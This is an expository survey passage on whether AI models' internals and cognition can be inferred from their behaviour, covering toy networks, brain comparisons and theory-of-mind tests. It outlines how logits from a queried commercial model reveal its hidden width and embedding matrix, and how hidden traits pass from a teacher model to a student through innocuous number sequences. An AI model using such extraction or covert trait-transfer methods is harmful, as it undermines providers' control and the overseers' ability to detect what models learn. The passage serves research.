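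Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They looked at whole groups of units together and found the flat disc of the pizza method in both networks. They argue that ordinary training doesn't produce the clock method. A network designed to keep the two numbers in separate parts of its input formed a torus instead, the surface of a ring doughnut.

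Some of this dispute is about how finely to distinguish algorithms. McCracken and colleagues point out that a standard way of searching a graph is the same algorithm whether the program stores its places in a linked list or a queue. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by testing whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it.

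Zhong and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b. Their two main networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Logits can thus show that two networks differ inside, but not whether they use different algorithms or differ only in detail.

### Two networks, one skull

Language models that do a task equally well can also use different parts to do it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random starting values. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The researchers replaced the activations of some attention heads with those from another prompt, and looked for the smallest set of heads for which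 this made the model give the other prompt's answer more than 95% of the time.

Some of the five models needed two heads and others three. In one, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A fixed threshold can turn a slight difference into an extra head, so the models may differ less than their head counts do. The models also matched only in accuracy, and may have assigned different probabilities.

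*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that give the same output for every input. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows all of a network's outputs. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people evolved pictures step by step without a fixed goal. The researchers used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters to reduce an error, to train a second network to draw the same skull.

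The evolved and trained networks are organised very differently. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes evolved networks whose units often stand for recognisable features, such as parts of a face, and where changing one connection tends to change the picture in a meaningful way. Changing a connection in the trained networks produces incoherent results. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, adjusting hair colour in such an image generator might also change the leaves in the background.

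Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because three colour values per pixel are too few to determine a wide layer, and most of the disorder is in earlier layers. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models have the same flaw, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, while language models learn from far more varied data.

The skulls do establish that a complete record of outputs can miss differences that matter once a network goes on learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* studied these differences using pairs of networks with the same outputs. As its title indicates, networks with the tidier organisation are less likely to lose old abilities when they acquire new ones.

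### Reading a model's width from its logits

Outputs can also reveal details of a model's design that its developer keeps secret. Suppose a model's vectors hold two numbers and its four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Someone who collects the logits for many prompts will notice that the first two logits determine the other two, and can conclude that the vectors hold two numbers.

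Carlini and colleagues turned this into a method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which they applied to commercial models that outsiders could only query. A model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in each of its vectors, and the number of entries is called its width. If an observer stacks the logits from more and more prompts in a matrix, the number of independent directions stops growing when it reaches the model's width. The same calculation recovers the table of token rows up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, as we would expect from the identifiability theorem.

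Some commercial interfaces don't return every logit, so Carlini and colleagues also worked out how to reconstruct the logits from more limited output, such as the log-probabilities of the top few tokens. How much an outsider can learn depends on what the provider's interface returns.

The final normalisation step places all the vectors on a sphere. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), this narrows the unknown matrix down to a rotation or reflection, which leaves distances between prompts unchanged. The paper also warns that the count of directions can overstate how much information the vectors contain if an earlier bottleneck has compressed it into fewer dimensions.

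We learn almost nothing about a model's cognition from its width, but we can learn more from its logits. The logits are a linear function of f(x), so under the diversity condition every linear probe on the last layer has an equivalent on the logits. An outsider with all the logits can therefore look for information in the last layer almost as well as someone with the activations.

### Cats in number sequences

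Even sampled text can carry traces of a model's internals that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a prompt to give a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue number sequences like "845, 778, 982". The output didn't mention cats, but student models trained on it sometimes picked up the obsession and named cats as their favourite animal.

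Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

A rough calculation shows why the starting point should matter. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. On any prompt, its logits then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the logits respond to small changes in the parameters. One step of training the student to copy those logits changes its parameters by a small multiple of JᵀJδ. The product of this change with δ is

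δ·(JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, if it moves it at all, and some of the teacher's other habits may come along. A student that started elsewhere has a different J, and the argument no longer works. Training on sampled text is a noisier version of the same process.

The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the title is right, the effect depends heavily on how the student learns and may be rarer than the first results suggested. Either way, the numbers contain information about the teacher that only a closely related model seems able to use. A person reading them learns nothing about cats, and the student's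 new habit doesn't show how the teacher represents cats.

### Text, logits and further training

For someone outside the company that runs a model, sampled text is the weakest evidence about its internals. In the example with five cities, an observer would need to sample about a million answers to the same question to see model 1 output "Lyon" once, but the logits for a single answer would show the difference between the models. Full logits are much better evidence, but they give strong guarantees only about the last layer.

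Permission to fine-tune a model adds the most, as long as the observer can still see its outputs. Fine-tuning shows how a model responds to new training, so it can expose differences between models with equal outputs, such as the two skull networks. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe needs this kind of access. But the new training may itself create what the observer finds, so the test needs a comparison model that lacks the original training.

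Access to the activations is even more useful. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a certain delay have the same probabilities for every input. An observer therefore cannot tell from those outputs which network produced them. By recording one internal unit, the observer can reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

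## Does learning to predict human writing produce human-like thinking?

A person and a language model can write the same email, but as with the clock and pizza networks, we can't tell from the outputs alone whether they work in the same way. Some researchers expect a model that predicts human text well to think like a person, because people produced its training text by thinking. Others expect the opposite, because predicting what a person will write is a different task from being that person.

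### Predicting a writer

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes. Someone writing the line "8633, 89, 97" only has to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model predicting the rest of the line from "8633" has to find the factors, which becomes extremely difficult for large numbers. Similarly, a model predicting a news article has to guess the previous day's events, which the journalist already knows.

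Yudkowsky also argues that an actress who knows someone well can imitate that person's mistakes without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that predicting human writing is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

Some readers objected that the post argues for a claim about the training task but draws a conclusion about the trained models. One added that only the difference between the tasks, not the difficulty, bears on how a model thinks. These objections seem right. Yudkowsky accepts that no GPT will factorise large numbers, so that example shows what a perfect predictor would have to do, but not how an actual model predicts an ordinary sentence.

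What does perfect prediction require? A reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes the essay *Simulators*, which describes the goal of such training as Bayes-optimal conditional inference. If the model doesn't know who wrote a text, this means

p(next word | text) = Σ p(writer | text) × p(next word | writer, text)

where the sum runs over possible writers. Suppose a transcript from a bar comes from Alice with probability 0.7 and from Carol with probability 0.3. Alice would say "another" next half of the time, and Carol a tenth of the time. The best prediction for "another" is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Alice never has to work out how likely she is to be Alice, so the predictor does something that neither speaker does. But it also needs to know how each of them would continue, and the formula leaves open how it finds out. It could go through steps like theirs or use a shortcut.

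Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a language model won't become like the people whose writing it learns to predict. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she might confuse one drinker with another and predict less well, so training that rewards good predictions would keep her sober. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because human brains are alike, whereas a language model starts out unlike any human mind.

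The example is convincing for a state such as drunkenness, which would disturb all of the actress's work, but less so for single steps of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that she may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, and a model may likewise develop parts that work through a problem as a writer would. The actress also already had a mind when she entered the bar, whereas a network has no way of working until it is trained, so we can't infer from the example how a trained network will work.

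How similar two processes are also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. A programmer predicting what a program will print may update its variables in the same order as the computer, without imitating the computer's circuits. Similarly, a model could follow the same steps as a writer but carry out each one differently.

### Bats and balloons

Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition*, reach a similar conclusion from the way people learn language. They accept that models' text is often indistinguishable from people's, but call the similarity purely functional, meaning that models do something similar by different means. They compare studying a language model to learn about human language with studying a hot-air balloon to learn about birds. In their view, even studying bats would be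 a closer match, since bats and birds evolved wings separately but for the same purpose.

Children learn to talk years before they can read, through speech, gesture and taking turns in conversation. They need 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer words than a large language model. Only 4,178 of the world's 7,168 living languages use a writing system, and no sign language has a widely used one. Cuskley and colleagues therefore argue that a system trained on text learns from a narrow and fairly recent by-product of language.

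These differences make it less likely that models process language as people do, but they don't rule it out. Bats and robins evolved flight separately, yet both stay in the air because of how air flows over their wings. A balloon also stays in the air, but because it is lighter than the air around it. Training history alone can't show whether a language model produces human-like text in the way people do, so researchers have to examine how the model works.

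### Text as a record of thought

The case for human-like thinking starts from the fact that a person thought up every sentence in a novel or a forum post. On this view, training on human writing is a kind of distillation, with people as the teachers. No model can memorise all its training text, so it has to compress the text, and the most compact description of what people write may include a description of how they think. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that a powerful enough learner recovers the structure that produced the text.

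Distillation does not guarantee that a student model will work like its teacher inside. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, the students that copied a teacher's probabilities matched its answers about birds but not its representations. A model that learns from human writing has less information than those students, because a text contains only the words the writer chose, not the probabilities of the words the writer might have chosen. Subliminal learning also worked mainly between models with the same starting point, which a transformer and a brain do not share.

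The most compact description also depends on the machine that uses it. Yudkowsky points out that a person can spend an hour writing a rap battle that a model has to predict on the fly, with a fixed number of layers per token. The model may not be able to fit an hour of trying out rhymes into those layers, in which case it needs another method or makes worse predictions. Llama, for example, adds numbers using circles, a method that schools don't teach.

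People who expect human-like thinking also point to mistakes that models share with humans. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which early language models showed some human-like cognitive biases. But if a mistake is common in the training text, a model, like Yudkowsky's actress, lowers its penalty by predicting it, whether or not it would have made the mistake itself.

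A human-like mistake is better evidence of how a model works if the training text doesn't contain it. For example, a pocket calculator's records contain no errors caused by inattention. If a model trained on them failed to carry a digit in long sums, as a tired person might, it could not have copied the error. The error would come from a limitation of the model's own that happens to resemble a human one.

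### Preparing for the apocalypse

The best-studied mistakes that models don't copy from people look rather unlike human ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such mistakes from the fact that models are trained to predict text. They expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even where probability should make no difference.

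One of the eleven tasks was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-letter version, but turned the 12-letter version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

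A perfect predictor would not make this mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer is proportional to

p(coded message | answer) × p(answer)

If the shift is known, only the right answer produces the coded message, so the first factor is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, and the second factor can't change the result. But a limited network may decode only approximately. Suppose its decoding favours the right answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both sentences are equally common in English, the right answer gets a probability of 95%. If the wrong one is 100 times more common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the right answer gets 17%.

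People also rely on expectations, for example when they read bad handwriting. But McCoy and colleagues describe their tasks as straightforward for people, and someone who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12. They conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system, shaped by its own pressures.

Newer models that write out long chains of thought do much better than GPT-4. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first such model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It scored about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but not when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them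 alphabetically than in reverse.

The length of o1's reasoning also depended on probability. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The effect of next-word training was weaker in o1 than in earlier models, and we can't tell from these tests how much of it remains in the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.

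### Training a model on people's choices

If training on text alone doesn't make a model choose as people do, it can be trained further on their choices. In 2025, Marcel Binz and others presented Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a written record of 160 psychological experiments containing 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did, and Binz and his colleagues proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

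Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that general-purpose models can nearly match Centaur. They used a game in which a player chooses one of two rockets, lands on one of two planets, and asks one of two aliens for treasure. Their models had no training on Psych-101, but a retrieval system added information about the game's rewards to the prompt. Each model's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

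| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without further training | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed | 0.67 |

The last row greatly weakens the reply. The retrieved information included which aliens would give treasure in the current round, and human players couldn't know that. Without it, the models did little better than guessing. The comparison also covers only one game, and Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, while Centaur gave its probabilities directly.

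Their conceptual objection doesn't depend on this experiment. Centaur's training rewards agreement with people's choices, so its success at predicting them doesn't show that it chooses in the same way. Psychologists think that players of the rocket game update the value of each option after every reward, plan using the probability of reaching each planet, and hold only three or four things in mind. Da Pelo and colleagues set out four requirements based on this account and find that Centaur meets only one, keeping information available from one step to the next. But they reached this conclusion mainly by reasoning from Centaur's design. Its parameters don't change during a game, but its activations may still track the value of each option, and only examining them could rule that out.

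A more damaging possibility is that models like Centaur just continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices, without using the details of the experiment. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this with their own fourteen models, trained on the same data. They replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, but left their earlier choices in the prompt. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and it made predictions worse than chance, so these models do use the content of the experiments.

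Fine-tuned language models don't need to be large to predict the choices of new participants. With enough adjustable parameters in the fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to a limit set by the randomness in people's choices. On 18 experiments of kinds the models had not seen, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur did better on new tasks than the model it was fine-tuned from, although that is an easier comparison than one with the best untuned model.

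Oh and Gobet see such models as a way to measure how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all, which seems the right use for them. They don't regard the models as theories of cognition, because the models don't explain how a person arrives at a choice.

### Learning from feedback

Equal scores can also conceal different ways of learning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a game in which players have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. It describes each player by how strongly feedback shifts their attention between the three rules. After the answer "correct",

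new attention = (1 − r) × old attention + r × feedback signal

After "incorrect", the same formula applies with a different number, p, in place of r. A player with a high p abandons a rule after one failure, while a player with a low p needs several. Two players can therefore win equally often but learn differently. The paper reports that language models decide almost optimally but don't learn like people.

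Language models may still learn a lot about the problems people have to solve. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) built a separate learning model whose expectations about everyday problems came from language models. It compared six models of how people sort things into categories, and estimated that the new model best explained 43% of people and an older model from psychology 41%, a gap smaller than the uncertainty. This makes it plausible that a language model can learn from text about the world human learning is suited to, even if it learns differently from people.

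### Reading a story in a scanner

Researchers can examine a model's internals directly by comparing them with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. In most of them, a person in a scanner reads or hears a story, and a language model processes the same text. The researchers then fit a linear map from the model's activations to the activity of each part of the brain, and test it on text they didn't use to fit it. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score.

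Several of the studies found higher brain scores for larger models. But larger models also have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and counted only what training added, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found much the same problem in comparisons of text and image models.

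Other results are harder to explain away. Merlin and Toneva removed the influence of individual words and of how well a model predicts the next word, and some similarity between the model and the brain's language regions remained. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-2 came close to its highest brain score after training on 100 million words, an amount they consider realistic for a child. So this kind of similarity doesn't seem to require the huge quantity of training text that Cuskley and colleagues stress.

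López-Cardona and colleagues reasonably conclude that brains and models may share abstract structure. But a brain score has the same weakness as a probe. It shows that a model's activations carry information that helps predict brain activity, not that the model and the brain use this information in the same way.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how little such correlations mean by asking language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions during the rocket game. The best model's numbers correlated with real recordings at 0.93, while Centaur's activations reached at most about 0.37. But the two figures measure different things. The prompt included an example of the typical pattern across the 14 regions, so a model could score well by roughly repeating it for every decision. Centaur's makers fitted a separate prediction for each region, so repeating an average pattern wouldn't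 help.

### After post-training

The arguments about predicting writers apply most directly to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Later training with reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers, whether or not a person would have written them. An assistant may apologise for a mistake because graders rewarded apologies, and it may do well on a reasoning test because it practised on similar problems. Neither behaviour is much evidence of what the model learned from human writing alone.

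Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, a larger collection with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people, to test how post-training affects a model's ability to predict human responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effects were small by the usual standards of psychology, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for adding vision.

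However, the gap for models that follow instructions has widened, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that reasoning training then replaces them with correct answers. Part of the gap could come from post-trained models being too sure of one answer, but the researchers found that this can't explain all of it.

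Telling a model a participant's age, nationality or education hardly changed its predictions of their responses. A model can therefore predict what people tend to do without being able to play a particular person the way Yudkowsky's actress could, at least from a description this short.

Post-training can also make a model's behaviour more human-like, as Centaur shows, but its effect depends on the kind of likeness measured. Training to follow instructions made models worse at predicting people's choices, but in the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, it raised brain scores by about 6% or made no significant difference.

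There is good evidence that base models predict much of what people do in experiments, and moderate evidence that their activations share some structure with activity in the brain's language regions. Both could be true even if models and people go through different steps. The models' errors on the cipher task are evidence that they go through different steps on that task. Yudkowsky's conclusion that models don't think like people may well be correct for many tasks, but the training task alone isn't enough to establish it.

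## What can behavioural tests establish about a model's cognition?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imaginary lookup machine to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type within an hour and in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it picks a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line.

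The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. He accepts that Martians whose mental processes were very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as they didn't just look up their answers.

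One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the programmers would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including physically impossible ones.

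This reply works against the definition, but people who test a real model want to know what is probably going on inside it, and real models have limited memory. Suppose a tester builds short stories by drawing two names, an object and two hiding places at random from lists of 1,000 each, which gives 10¹⁵ possible stories. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds about 10¹² bits, so even at one bit per answer it could store answers to only about one story in a thousand. If it relied only on stored answers and otherwise guessed between the two hiding places, it would get all 20 of 20 random stories right about once in a million attempts.

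Success on new cases can therefore rule out a lookup table, but not a shortcut. Block suggests that a machine could save memory by combining some stored conversations with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". He thinks such tricks only delay the point at which there are too many conversations to store. But a test on one narrow topic may never reach that point, and a one-line rule could answer all 10¹⁵ stories.

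### Maxi's chocolate

The false-belief test is a good example because psychologists have used it for decades and a very simple rule is enough to pass it. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in the early 1980s, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. The children were asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. To answer correctly, a child apparently has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi believes it is. Psychologists treat this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know.

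*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) summarises tests of language models on such stories. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that large commercial models did as well as older children or adults. But when Ullman (2023) and Shapira and others (2024) made small changes to the wording, models failed questions they had previously answered correctly.

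The rule "name the place where the object was at first" explains both results. It gives the right answer for Maxi. If Maxi watches from the doorway while his mother moves the chocolate, most of the story's words can stay the same, but the rule now gives the wrong answer. A test with only false-belief stories can't distinguish this rule from an understanding of Maxi's situation.

### Failures that mislead

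The failures alone don't establish that models have no theory of mind. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a person or system does with it on a given occasion. A nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks when their strange errors reflect a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

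Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the competence being tested. A model can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The first method also requires the model to understand what a grammar judgement is and to answer in the right form. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the same point about tests of false beliefs. A base model may not answer a question in the required format, but the probabilities it gives to possible story endings may still reveal the competence.

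Critics may also demand too much of models. Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between neural networks and people. In a 2023 study by Trott and others, people answered only 83% of false-belief questions correctly, so a model that gets one in six wrong has done no worse than they did. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's errors as lapses while counting every error by a model against it.

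The distinction is easy to abuse, since anyone can blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. It becomes useful when researchers can remove that factor. If a model fails when it has to answer in a certain format but succeeds when researchers instead compare the probabilities it assigns, the format was probably the problem. If it still fails, the format doesn't explain the failure.

### Tests that are in the training data

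Successes can mislead too, because a language model may have learned the answer from its training text. Unlike a four-year-old who answers correctly about Maxi, the model may have been trained on Wimmer and Perner's paper, along with textbooks, blog posts and exam answers that retell the story and explain the solution.

Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

odds of competence after a pass = odds before × P(pass | competence) / P(pass | no competence)

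Suppose a child with the competence passes a set of such stories 90% of the time and a child without it passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the child has the competence by 9. Suppose a model with the competence also passes 90% of the time, but a model without it passes 85% of the time because it has learned which answers such stories usually call for. The same result then multiplies the odds that the model has the competence by only about 1.06.

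The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in testing for sentience. A system trained on human writing may produce the signs that people take as evidence of feelings, whether or not it feels anything. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner similarly argues that a model can imitate the way other mental capacities show up in people's speech without having those capacities.

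Jones, a character in Block's paper, resembles such a model. He plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play shows their intelligence, not his. How far the comparison applies to a language model depends on how much it copies. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that critics who attribute a model's success to memory often give no evidence of how much it relies on memory. They add that people also use memory in tasks that seem to require reasoning. The gaming problem is a reason to distrust a familiar test, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has copied its answers.

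### Ed's keys

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in a study published in March 2026. They tested 17 variants of open models on 12 stories in 16 versions each, or 192 items. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. In half of the versions Ed watches her do it, so he has a true belief, and in the other half he doesn't see it. The story then ends in one of two ways:

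- "Ed thinks the keys are in the"
- "Ed goes to get the keys from the"

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "hall" and "study", so the model didn't have to follow instructions or produce an answer in a particular format. They also varied the order in which the story mentions the two rooms, so a model would gain nothing by always naming the room mentioned last.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that four simple strategies would give, followed by the results for four sizes of OLMo 2 after next-token training alone.

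| | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow what Ed saw | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always name the new place | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always name the old place | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place after "thinks", new place after "goes" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
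| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The word "thinks" pushes the 13-billion-parameter model's answers towards the keys' old place, whether or not Ed saw Seana move them. With "thinks", the model got 94% right on false beliefs, but when Ed had watched Seana move the keys, its answer for where he thinks they are was still usually the hall. Someone who tested it only on false beliefs, and only with "thinks", might therefore conclude that it understands Ed better than most people do. Across the 17 variants, "thinks" also raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones.

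The models do respond to what Ed saw as well. One can measure this by how much more often a model names the hall when Ed missed the move than when he watched it, which equals

accuracy on false beliefs + accuracy on true beliefs − 1

For the 13-billion model this is 0.44 with "goes" and only 0.13 with "thinks". For the 32-billion model it is 0.58 and 0.33. The 1-billion model scores almost zero with both, so what Ed saw has almost no effect on its answers. The larger models' sensitivity could still be shallow, because the stories state that Ed "doesn't see" the move, and a model might have learned to name the old place after those words. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain because there are only 12 stories.

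Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned the effect of "thinks" from the way people write. We say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" if Bo did go, and "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" if we are unsure or know that he didn't. So in ordinary text, "thinks" is a hint that the belief may be wrong. Trott and others found in 2026 that such verbs affect people's answers in similar ways. Adults also do somewhat worse on the true-belief stories, but the difference in performance between true-belief and false-belief stories is much larger in models.

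Post-training changed the effect but didn't remove it. Models trained to follow instructions did better on false beliefs with "goes", while models trained to reason did worse. The researchers measured only the probabilities of preset endings, so their results don't show how a reasoning model would answer after writing out its reasoning. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and the strongest assistants of 2026 may do better.

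### A vector for "thinks"

The answers show that the ending of the story matters, but not what it changes inside the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore examined the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, for which the ending made an especially large difference. For each pair of stories that differed only in the ending, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the "goes" version from those of the "thinks" version. They call the average difference the think vector. To test it on a story, they calculated it from the other 11, so it couldn't contain information about the story being tested.

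They then added the vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them, which worked best in layers 10 to 12. When a story ended with "goes", adding the vector made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, just as the word "thinks" does. When a story ended with "thinks", subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. But adding the vector on false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" also lowered accuracy, although it should have pushed the model further towards the right answer. The researchers suspect that the extra push was disruptive because the model was already close to perfect on these stories.

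The intervention is evidence that the same internal direction shifts answers in many stories, which the answers alone could not establish. The abstract calls the vector the causal driver of the behaviour, which is too strong a claim for an experiment on one model. The vector also contains every difference between the two endings, so it includes more than the idea of thinking. For example, one ending uses where the keys "are" and the other uses where Ed "goes". One important check, asking the model factual questions about the same stories, is left to future work. If the vector also made the model answer that the keys really are in the hall, it would have little to do with Ed's beliefs.

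The experiment also did not identify the part of the model that tracks what Ed saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the word "thinks" interferes with social reasoning, sometimes helpfully. They have good evidence that the word interferes with something, but much less evidence that it is social reasoning.

### Does the model believe anything?

Even if a model got every version right, whether it believes that Ed thinks the keys are in the hall would depend on what a belief is.

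Some philosophers think that the right pattern of behaviour is enough. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) defend a view called interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, worked out a way to test whether a model meets such a standard. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment gave the higher result. They asked 16 questions about every case, and then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no questions, they assumed that

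log odds of "yes" to question j = α_j + β_j × log odds of z

where α_j and β_j belong to the question and z belongs to the case. If the model has no stable opinion about a patient, no value of z will fit its different answers.

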